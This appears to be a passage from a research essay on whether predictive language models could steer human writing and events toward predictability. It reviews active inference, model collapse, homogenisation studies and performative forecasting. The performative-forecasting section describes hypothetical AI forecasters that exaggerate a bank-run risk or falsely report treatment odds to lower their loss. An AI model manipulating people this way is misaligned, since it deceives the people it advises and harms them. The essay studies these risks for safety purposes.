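What people like to copy may depend on what models have shown them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to Ferbach's analysis. In this version, users' preferences move partway towards the new model's typical output after each round of retraining. If developers train only on outputs that users selected, any kind of output can become the only one left, provided it starts with a large enough advantage. The end result then depends on the starting point rather than on which output people would originally have liked best or which is easiest to predict.

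Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model in each round, so the initial preference probably caused most of the change. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten categories stayed close to equal, whatever the users initially preferred.

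If the synthetic share is small enough, the system provably always reaches the same end point. But even if users are at most about seven times as likely to choose the output that suits them best as the one that suits them least, the proof applies only when less than 0.3% of the data are synthetic. The experiment was stable at 10%, with much stronger preferences, so real systems may tolerate far more synthetic data than the proof guarantees.

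As in Hardt's theorem, the stabilising data come from a source that models never influence. Photographs of cats meet this requirement fairly well, because cats look the same whatever image generators produce. New human writing may not meet it if the writers have learned some of their phrases and explanations from chatbots.

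## Whether a predictor that could steer would prefer a predictable world

Ordinary retraining does not reward a language model for changing the text it predicts, but selection between models might. If some process did produce a model that lowers its prediction error by changing the world, Kulveit and colleagues expect that the model would make the world match its predictions. Kulveit also expects a system without preferences to make its surroundings more predictable. These outcomes differ, because a world can match a model's predictions exactly and still be varied. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued about a similar question about animals.

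### The dark room problem

An empty, dark and silent room contains almost nothing surprising. If animals act to minimise surprise, they should find such a room and stay there, but most do not. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), which they wrote as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

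Thornton posed a dilemma for the theory, because how surprised an agent is depends on how it interprets what it senses. A spectator who comes to watch football and sees the players running round the edge of the pitch may decide that this is an athletics meeting and stop being surprised. If the theory allows agents any interpretation at all, it becomes true by definition. If agents interpret nothing and only register how often each sensation occurs, the theory is no longer true by definition, but it predicts that they will sit in the dark.

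Friston replied that the problem comes from confusing two quantities. The entropy of an animal's sensations, H(s), measures only how varied they are. Average surprise, which he writes H(s|m), also depends on the animal's model, m. Like a language model's loss, it is the entropy plus the divergence of the sensations from the model.

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among four views of a meadow. In the dark room, the entropy is zero but the average surprise is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. In a meadow where the four views are equally common, the entropy is 1.39 and the average surprise is 1.40. The animal is therefore less surprised in the more varied place. Friston added that dark-room agents do exist, since some animals have evolved to live in caves.

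Thornton thought this left too much open. He imagined four camera robots in a football stadium that all minimise surprise but calculate it differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, a robot that expects images to consist of blobs does nothing. One that expects textured surfaces wanders until it finds a tartan flag to look at. Another, whose model includes football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answered that selection would favour the robot whose model had the lowest average free energy in that environment. Clark accepted that creatures with our expectations would not be drawn to the dark room. But he doubted that minimising free energy could explain every important feature of those creatures, and pointed out that many different species thrive in the same wood.

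### Whether expectations can replace desires

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) cites the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that hunger need not drive a predictor out of a dark room, because the hunger is perfectly predictable. A person lying there can foresee that they will get hungrier and then die.

Fixed priors, expectations that evidence does not revise, make hunger surprising again. Sun and Firestone object to this solution because people on hunger strike seem to revise the very expectation that is supposed to be fixed. They also argue that if theorists can add a new expectation for everything people do, the theory can accommodate any behaviour. Theorists could explain dancing, for example, by saying we predict that we won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing.

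In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that animals survive because their predictions are optimistic. An animal keeps expecting enough glucose during a famine, so it keeps looking for food. It holds some expectations with more confidence, or precision, than others, and the most precise ones prevail. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily has higher precision than the expectation of being fed.

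Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that meets every bodily need. Most people would still leave. They also argue that a prediction counts as optimistic only if it is about something the person wants, so appealing to optimistic predictions brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. Pessimistic predictions should also fulfil themselves, but they often don't. For example, someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them.

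Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently restated the dark room objection, and Lundh defends the theory by repeating that surprise is always relative to a particular model. That answers the original objection but not the one from Sun and Firestone. They accept that suitable expectations would make an animal leave the room, but question whether the theory can explain those expectations.

### Curiosity and expected free energy

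*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates why animals avoid empty places from why they explore new ones. Fixed priors explain only the avoidance. If the animal in the meadow expected one of the four views slightly more than the others, it would minimise its average surprise by staring at that view forever.

To explain exploration, active inference uses expected free energy, G, which is lower for better plans:

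G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log probability of preferred observations)

The second term, with its minus sign, is the expected surprise measured against the agent's preferences.

Suppose a rabbit in a dark burrow thinks there is an even chance that a fox is outside. Its preferences assign probability 0.4 to seeing darkness, 0.4 to seeing an empty field and 0.2 to seeing a fox.

| Plan | Expected information gain | Expected surprise against preferences | G |
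|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Look outside | 0.69 | 1.26 | 0.57 |

The rabbit looks outside, although it would have stayed in based on its preferences alone. If it sees a fox that is likely to remain there, it would learn nothing from a second look, which would have a G of 1.61, so it stays in the burrow.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues responded to the dark room problem by arguing that an agent can minimise its prediction error over the long term only by learning about the world, even if its error rises for a while. Sun and Firestone asked how long the long term is. A dying person who finally takes a trip they have always dreamed of has little time left to benefit from better predictions.

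Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who wrote that reply with a fourth researcher, had themselves raised a mathematical difficulty in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). They extended free energy to future observations in what they considered the most natural way, and the resulting quantity penalises information gain. The standard G contains an additional term that rewards information gain, so curiosity does not follow directly from minimising free energy in the future. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* likewise distinguishes the average free energy of future observations from the quantity that researchers usually call expected free energy.

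### A predictor without preferences or curiosity

Neither standard answer to the dark room problem applies to a pretrained language model, because it has no body to regulate and its loss contains no term for information gain. Kulveit told Filan that a system without preferences would make its surroundings more predictable and also explore a bit to understand where its sensory inputs come from.

A formula in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) fits this description. If an agent infers hidden states exactly and has no separate preferences, its expected free energy is:

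G = −(expected information gain) + (entropy of future observations)

The entropy term favours the dark room, while the information term favours exploration. For the rabbit, the entropy and information gain of looking outside are both 0.69, so G is zero, the same as for staying in the burrow. A rabbit without preferences would have no reason to choose one over the other. It would avoid a television showing static, which is varied but reveals nothing about the world. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) uses "ambiguity" for the uncertainty about observations that remains even when the agent knows the hidden states. An agent without preferences would make its surroundings less ambiguous, but not necessarily less varied.

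A pretrained model's loss has no term that rewards gaining information, so varied text raises the loss even when the variety is informative. Training on a fixed text can reduce only the part of the loss due to divergence between the model's predictions and the text's distribution, but a model that could steer the text might also reduce the text's entropy.

The following table shows the difference for writers who say that the kettle is on the "stove" or the "hob".

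| Situation | Writers who choose "stove" | Model's probability of "stove" | Divergence | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model fits varied text | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Text changes to match a model | 80% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone adopts the model's favourite | 100% | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Everyone adopts the other word | 0% | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| The model then learns the other word | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

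Low variety is neither necessary nor sufficient for a close match between the text and the model. In the first row, the text matches the model perfectly and is as varied as two words allow. In the fourth, the text has no variety and matches the model very poorly.

The table also shows that a model with fixed predictions has a lower loss when everyone uses the word it rates most likely than when the text matches its probabilities. If the model can also learn, it can reach the same low loss on any uniform text, including text that uses only the word it originally rated less likely. A steering model without preferences would therefore have no lasting reason to steer text towards its initial predictions. Those predictions would matter mainly because they might determine which uniform text was easiest to reach.

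Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, describe the same division in general terms. An agent can choose actions to make its expected observations match a desired distribution, or to maximise the average log probability that the distribution assigns them. They prove that the second objective equals the first plus a pressure to reduce entropy. In a simulation where the desired distribution had two peaks, matching reproduced both almost exactly, while maximising log probability produced a single, very sharp peak.

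Matching may explain why, when one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time instead of always picking the better one. But a language model's loss is an average negative log probability, so a model that steered to reduce its loss would follow the second objective.

The loss also measures the predictability of the text, not of the events it describes. A model that reduced the loss might resemble the robot with the tartan flag. If newspapers reported every election in the same stock phrases, their reports would become easier to predict even if the results did not.

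### Where an optimism bias would come from

If a predictor could steer, preferences could lead it to seek something other than a predictable world. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that, for an agent without preferences, the state with the lowest free energy is the best fit between its model and the world. If the agent has preferences, that state also includes the outcomes it is disposed to seek.

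In a comment under Kulveit and Hadshar's post, Janus, who wrote the essay *Simulators*, asked where such preferences come from. Janus argued that an active inference system needs something like an optimism bias to pursue coherent goals, so that it predicts good futures and acts to bring them about. Janus was unsure how animals come to have this bias, but thought natural selection would obviously favour it. A simulator without the bias would presumably also act to make the world more predictable if it learned from the effects of its output, though probably in a very different direction from an animal. Janus expected the same of a model with a bias from reinforcement learning.

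Kulveit answered that circuits for regulating temperature, glucose and hormones evolved before large brains. He guesses that evolution then connected a general predictive system to these circuits and fixed a few expectations about their signals, such as not being hungry. He told Filan that DNA has too little room to specify a person's career but probably enough to specify that an animal should look for food and a mate.

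This gives Van de Cruys and colleagues a possible source for optimistic predictions. It also supports part of Sun and Firestone's criticism, because the older circuits, rather than surprise minimisation, would determine what an animal is optimistic about.

A language model has no older circuits of this kind, so its developers have to supply any substitute. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) describes a separate active inference layer that calculates both terms of G for a system of several language models. Post-training is the more common method. Kulveit told Filan that a model might implicitly pull other text towards the beliefs that post-training has fixed in it, and compared this to the worry that chatbots will impose their developers' politics on society. Such a model would favour particular views, whether or not they made text more uniform.

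Janus suggested giving a model an optimism bias towards what people truly value and then closing the loop, but acknowledged that this would still require solving the full alignment problem. Sun and Firestone's point about pessimism also applies here. A system that fulfils its predictions would fulfil the bad ones too, and human writing contains many predictions of disaster.

### Forecasts that pay off by changing events

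Research on forecasting leads to a similar conclusion about predictability without relying on active inference. A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. It is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they believe. One proper rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. A language model's loss is the negative of this score.

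Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate when the forecast affects the outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to help decide whether to withdraw their money. With the reader response the researchers chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The loss is 0.33 for the forecasts of 10% and 90%, and 0.67 for the forecast of 60%.

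But a forecaster can do better by exaggerating. With the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is about 97%, which makes the true probability of a run about 94% and gives a loss of 0.25. The best reassuring forecast is about 5.5%, with a loss of 0.30. An AI that chose its forecasts to minimise its loss would therefore help to bring down the bank, only because readers' behaviour in this example makes failure slightly easier to predict than survival.

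Oesterheld and colleagues designed scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to accurate as one likes, provided there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a language model chooses among thousands of tokens. Training that ignores the forecast's influence avoids the exaggeration. If the newspaper repeatedly retrained its AI to match what had happened, the forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. What happened to the bank would then depend on the initial forecast, even though the AI's training didn't reward it for influencing the bank.

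*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that the incentive favours extreme outcomes because strictly proper rules of this kind give an honest forecaster a higher expected score when the true probabilities are further from even. Hudson notes that, in the worst case, a system could threaten human survival, because "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". The system would need enormous influence and a strong tendency to use it to improve its score.

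Hudson repeats an example from earlier work that shows how advice could go wrong. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with one treatment and 25% with another. If an AI adviser reports these chances honestly, the patient chooses the first treatment and the adviser's expected loss is 0.69. If the adviser falsely gives the first treatment a 20% chance, the patient chooses the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The false forecast does not add to the adviser's loss because the patient never tries the first treatment.

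Hudson's remedy is to use at least two advisers and score each relative to the others. With two, each adviser's score is its own result minus its rival's. Moving the patient to the more predictable treatment improves both results equally, so the benefit cancels out. The patient can also rely on whichever adviser gives the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one adviser falsely gives the first treatment a 20% chance, the other can then improve its relative score by being honest whenever the false report would affect the choice.

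In experiments in a simple environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the choice. The training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than just taking away the incentive did. But the main proofs assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Competition between AI companies would not automatically have the same effect, because developers normally train each language model to reduce its own loss, without subtracting a rival's loss.

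Forecasts can also be accurate, in the sense that they agree with how often events occur, without making the world predictable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that an algorithm can efficiently find such forecasts however abruptly people respond to them. The same forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest error of any available forecasts, when each is judged on the outcomes it brings about.

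Suppose an election is a coin toss whenever the published forecast gives each candidate between 45% and 55%, but the favourite always wins if the forecast is more lopsided. A forecast of 50% is accurate and has a loss of 0.69, and retraining would not change it. A forecast of 100% for either candidate is also accurate and has a loss of zero. A forecaster that steered to reduce its loss would therefore give one candidate 100%, and its loss would be the same whichever candidate it picked.

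## Whether human writing is becoming more predictable

A predictor that steered only to reduce its loss would gain from making text more uniform. Some kinds of text have become more uniform since people began to use language models. But models could have this effect without steering, by chance or because people copy them, so the trend alone does not show that models steer.

### Training models on their own output

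Researchers can run a small version of the training-data loop by training each model on text that the previous one wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, started with a 125-million-parameter model and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model wrote a continuation for every passage, and the researchers trained the next model on those continuations, then repeated the process. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also wrote some sequences that the first model would never have produced, and they became worse at predicting the original articles. When the researchers added a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

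Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. Models lose rare kinds of text first, and later their output narrows until it barely resembles the original data. As a result, most of the models' own text becomes easier to predict, but the models get worse at predicting human text.

Part of the narrowing came from the researchers' use of beam search, which made each model's output less varied than its probabilities implied. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments, in which models deteriorated faster when a setting made them favour probable tokens.

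### How diversity disappears by chance

Variety would shrink even if every model copied its training data perfectly. Suppose each model learns from a sample of *n* items from its predecessor's output and reproduces the frequencies in that sample exactly. Let H, the diversity of a model's output, be the probability that two items drawn from it at random are different.

Now draw two items from the next model. With probability 1/n, both go back to the same training sample, so they are identical. Otherwise they go back to two separate draws from the previous model, which differ with probability H. On average, each round therefore multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/n, and after *t* rounds:

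expected H_t = H_0 × (1 − 1/n)^t

Diversity falls by 39% in 100 rounds with 200 samples per round, but by only 0.01% with a million. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) confirmed the formula by simulation, then compared it with trained networks. Networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost diversity faster than predicted, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

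Rare items are the most likely to disappear. An item with frequency p is missing from a sample of n with probability (1 − p)^n. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand items and the sample contains 200, the phrase has an 82% chance of vanishing in the first round, after which a perfect copier can never bring it back. In the other 18% of cases, it becomes about 5.5 times as common on average, so its expected frequency stays exactly the same, as Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. The text becomes more predictable even though nothing in the process favours common phrases or predictable text.

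Frequent words disappear very slowly. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurs 100 times has at least a 99% chance of surviving 20 rounds.

### How much human text prevents collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. The loss on held-out original stories rose steadily when each model's stories replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The researchers repeated the comparison with an image generator trained on faces. Keeping the old data considerably slowed the generator's deterioration, but the faces still became less diverse and lost details such as glasses.

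*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for simplified models, that the harm from synthetic data generally persists unless its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the results above, because the paper compares models with ones trained only on real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Errors can stop growing and still be higher than they would have been without synthetic data.

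Gilestro calculates how much diversity survives if *m* fresh human samples join each round. When these are a small minority, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in human text. One sample per round preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, regardless of the amount of model-written text. The number of human samples determines how much variety disappears by chance, whereas Hardt's result from the theory of retraining concerns how quickly a model's bias fades, which depends on the share of human text.

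Ten human samples are too few to preserve a particular rare item. If something occurs once in 10,000 human samples, a training round that includes 10,000 such samples has only a 63% chance of containing it. Developers train on far more human text than this, so common ways of writing are unlikely to disappear, but unusual ones still could.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of training and found no deterioration when natural text was mixed with web text rephrased by a model, but textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that the effect of synthetic text need not be proportional to its share of the training data. For Wikipedia text, the paper suggests that models learn more readily from synthetic text than from human text, so a moderate share can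 have almost the same effect as a large one.

### How alike different models' answers are

If each model had different habits, people using different models might still produce varied text. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether models differ by giving three creativity tests to seven models from different companies and to 102 people. They scored how much the answers differed in meaning, with higher scores indicating more variety.

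| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Write down a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually count 0.8 as large. Taken individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. Telling the models to be as bold as possible raised their distance on the first test to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

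Stories show a similar pattern. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected human stories from an online forum and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. In a sample of comparisons, human judges read a story by one model and chose whether a different model's story or a human's had the more similar plot. They chose the model's story 91% of the time. When the first story was by a person, they still usually chose a model's story over another person's, but there were only 11 such comparisons.

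We would expect this if models write something close to the average human story. Imagine human stories as points spread evenly around a circle with a radius of 1. Two of them are about 1.27 apart on average, but the centre is only 1 away from each. A story at the centre therefore resembles each human story more than human stories typically resemble one another, and a collection of such stories has almost no variety.

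The best-known study of similarity between models is less conclusive. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study had no human answers for comparison and that any two answers to the same request will have something in common. Even among pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the study's similarity threshold of 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared request did not explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

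Language models' writing is less varied than people's in only some respects. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that people used more varied sentence constructions than any of the models, but that every model except one used a more varied vocabulary than people did. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that newer models generally made a wider range of claims about the world than older ones, but a narrower range than a simple web search returned.

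### Writing with a model's help

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, randomly assigned 293 people to write a short story without help, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Readers unaware of the groups rated stories from the five-idea group as 8.1% more novel than unassisted ones. But the assisted stories were more similar to each other, by 10.7% of the range among unassisted stories when one idea was available and by 8.9% when five were. Assisted stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than unassisted stories.

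In that experiment, people wrote the stories themselves, but often a model writes a draft and a person revises it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) tested whether people can restore their own style by editing. The edited texts were 0.69 standard deviations less alike than the model's drafts, but still 1.42 standard deviations more alike than texts the same people had written alone. People added individual touches but left in traces of the model that were common to everyone.

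Predictability is not quite the same as similarity between texts. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is *e* raised to a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite people's personal narratives, then measured perplexity with GPT-2, a model that predates the widespread use of chatbots.

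| Text | Perplexity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original narratives | 22.8 | 3.13 |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 3.08 |
| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet | 20.7 | 3.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | 2.87 |

All three models made the text easier to predict, although Gemini's effect was small. GPT-2 was not trained on these models' output, so the rewritten text must have moved closer to patterns that were already common.

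*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) likewise found that model-written text was more predictable, with a perplexity of 30.2 compared with 40.0 for human text. But it was also less repetitive by one measure, as a standard compression program reduced it to only 59% of its original size, compared with 54% for the human text. The paper suggests this is because the models chose likely continuations from a wider vocabulary.

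### Vocabulary in papers and speech

After ChatGPT's release, certain words suddenly became more common in scientific papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts and had changed scientific vocabulary more than the Covid pandemic did.

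However, a new favourite word doesn't necessarily make text more predictable. Suppose 1% of authors write "delve into" a subject and 99% write "look into" it. The entropy of that choice, and so the lowest possible average loss, is 0.06 nats. If "delve" rises to 20%, the entropy rises to 0.50 nats. Authors have moved towards the model's word choice, but their verb has become harder to predict. It would become easier to predict again only if most of them adopted "delve".

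*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts from different fields, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that authors' native languages leave fainter traces in the English of papers written since language models became available. These traces faded further when the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts.

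It is hard to tell from papers whether people now write differently, because a model may have written the sentences, so speech is better evidence. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracked 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts and compared each word's frequency with an estimate of how it would have changed without ChatGPT. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 15 clearly changed trend after its release. Eleven of the twelve largest changes were increases, and the other was a decrease in "underscore".

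The average shift was 0.030 for the most favoured words and 0.004 for the vocabulary as a whole, on the study's logarithmic scale. The first figure is more than twice the most that chance would usually produce. Some podcasters may have read from scripts that a chatbot helped to write, so some of the change may not be imitation. The study measured individual words, and a shift in a few dozen of them does not show that speech as a whole has become more predictable.

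### Three explanations for growing similarity

Models may produce text with little variety because of how developers train them, people may imitate what they read, or models may steer people toward more predictable writing. Different predictions follow from each explanation.

| Explanation | Where the change should appear | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Model text is narrower than human text | In text that a model wrote or edited | People writing without a model |
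| People imitate models | In unassisted writing and speech as well | People not encountering model-written text |
| Models steer | In output that can influence text on which the model or its successors will train | Cutting the link from that output to their training |

The first explanation has the most direct support. Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with the help of a basic language model, or with the help of one trained on human feedback. According to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), essays written with the feedback-trained model were less diverse, and Padmakumar and He attributed this to the text the model contributed. The post-editing experiment also supports this explanation, since the shared features were left over from the drafts.

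Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories and found at least one of 11 words in 88.3% of them. About half contained a lighthouse, and the name "Elias" was 900 times as common as in recent English novels. They then searched the training data of one of the models, OLMo 3. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining text, and only 3.8% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of them. The proportion was 3% in the sample conversations, 8% in the data showing which answers people prefer, and 11% in the reinforcement learning data.

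The pattern therefore seems to come from post-training, which made something rare in the data common in the models' output. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training led models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice, but they did not test this. Similar post-training data could explain why different companies' models tell the same stories. Some of that data may come from other models, in which case the pattern has spread as models were trained on each other's output.

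In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), six models also exaggerated what was already common. Corrections made up 25% of teachers' comments on essays but 56% of the models'. A model that always gave the most typical answer would behave this way even if no one later trained on its output.

The podcast study is the best evidence for imitation. Doshi and Hauser's experiment shows a short-term version, in which writers stayed close to an idea they had just read. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a social loop in which people adopt a model's phrases, institutions keep some of them, and other people then learn those. This loop could continue for years even if no one retrained the model.

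### If human text is no longer a fixed anchor

Gilestro's formula, like Hardt's theorem, assumes that new human text comes from a source that never changes. If people imitate the style of language models, that assumption is false.

If human writing becomes less diverse, the diversity of models trained on it settles at a proportionally lower level. Suppose ten human samples per round preserve 95% of the diversity of human writing, and imitation then reduces the diversity of that writing by a tenth. The models will settle at about 86% of the original diversity, and adding more human samples can raise this to at most 90%. In Gilestro's simulations, when a line of models' own collapsed output became its new reference, the models never recovered the items they had lost.

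Text from before 2022 remains a fixed reference point for human writing, but it doesn't include later events, slang or discoveries. Developers who want current human text have to collect it from people who have been reading chatbot output. The podcast results suggest that people's vocabulary has shifted somewhat, but they don't show how much the rest of their language has changed or whether it will keep changing.

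### What evidence of steering would look like

Suppose researchers start many separate lines of models from the same corpus and train each line on its own output. If only chance is at work, a rare phrase will vanish from most lines and spread in a few, but its average frequency across the lines will not change. If the same phrases become more common in nearly every line, something other than chance must be favouring them.

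Human writing could become more predictable without language models steering it. Beam search favours probable phrases, and readers may choose which outputs to publish. Riis calls the second process selection and shows that its effect depends on what people select. If they select for quality or novelty, the text can keep more of its structure than it would if outputs were reused unfiltered. To detect steering, researchers would have to show that a model's behaviour depends on whether its output reaches later models in its own line.

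Researchers could adapt the "context swapping" that Krueger and colleagues used with simple learners. Each model's output would help train its own successor in one group and another model's successor in the other. Developers would use the same criterion in both groups to choose which models to continue, such as how well they predicted the latest text. Post-training and imitation should narrow the text equally in both groups. If the models also steer text to make it easier for their successors to predict, the first group's text should become more predictable than the second's.

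The earlier example of an overused phrase suggests a second sign of steering. A model that minimised its loss this way would exaggerate how common the phrase is only where its output could affect later text. An ordinary chatbot may exaggerate it everywhere, because post-training has made it favour typical answers.

The studies of human writing and model similarity did not look for either sign, and none found evidence of steering. The laboratory loops were also unlikely to produce steering, because each model learned from a fixed set of text and the experimenters did not select models for making later text easier to predict. The closest result remains Krueger and colleagues' finding that simple learners can come to steer when an outer process selects them.

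In the lighthouse stories, OLMo used nearly the same small set of names, places and professions as the other companies' models. Yet OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has far fewer users than OpenAI or Google, so its models have had much less opportunity to influence what people write. Shared training methods and data explain the similarity more easily than each model steering the world's text towards its own predictions.
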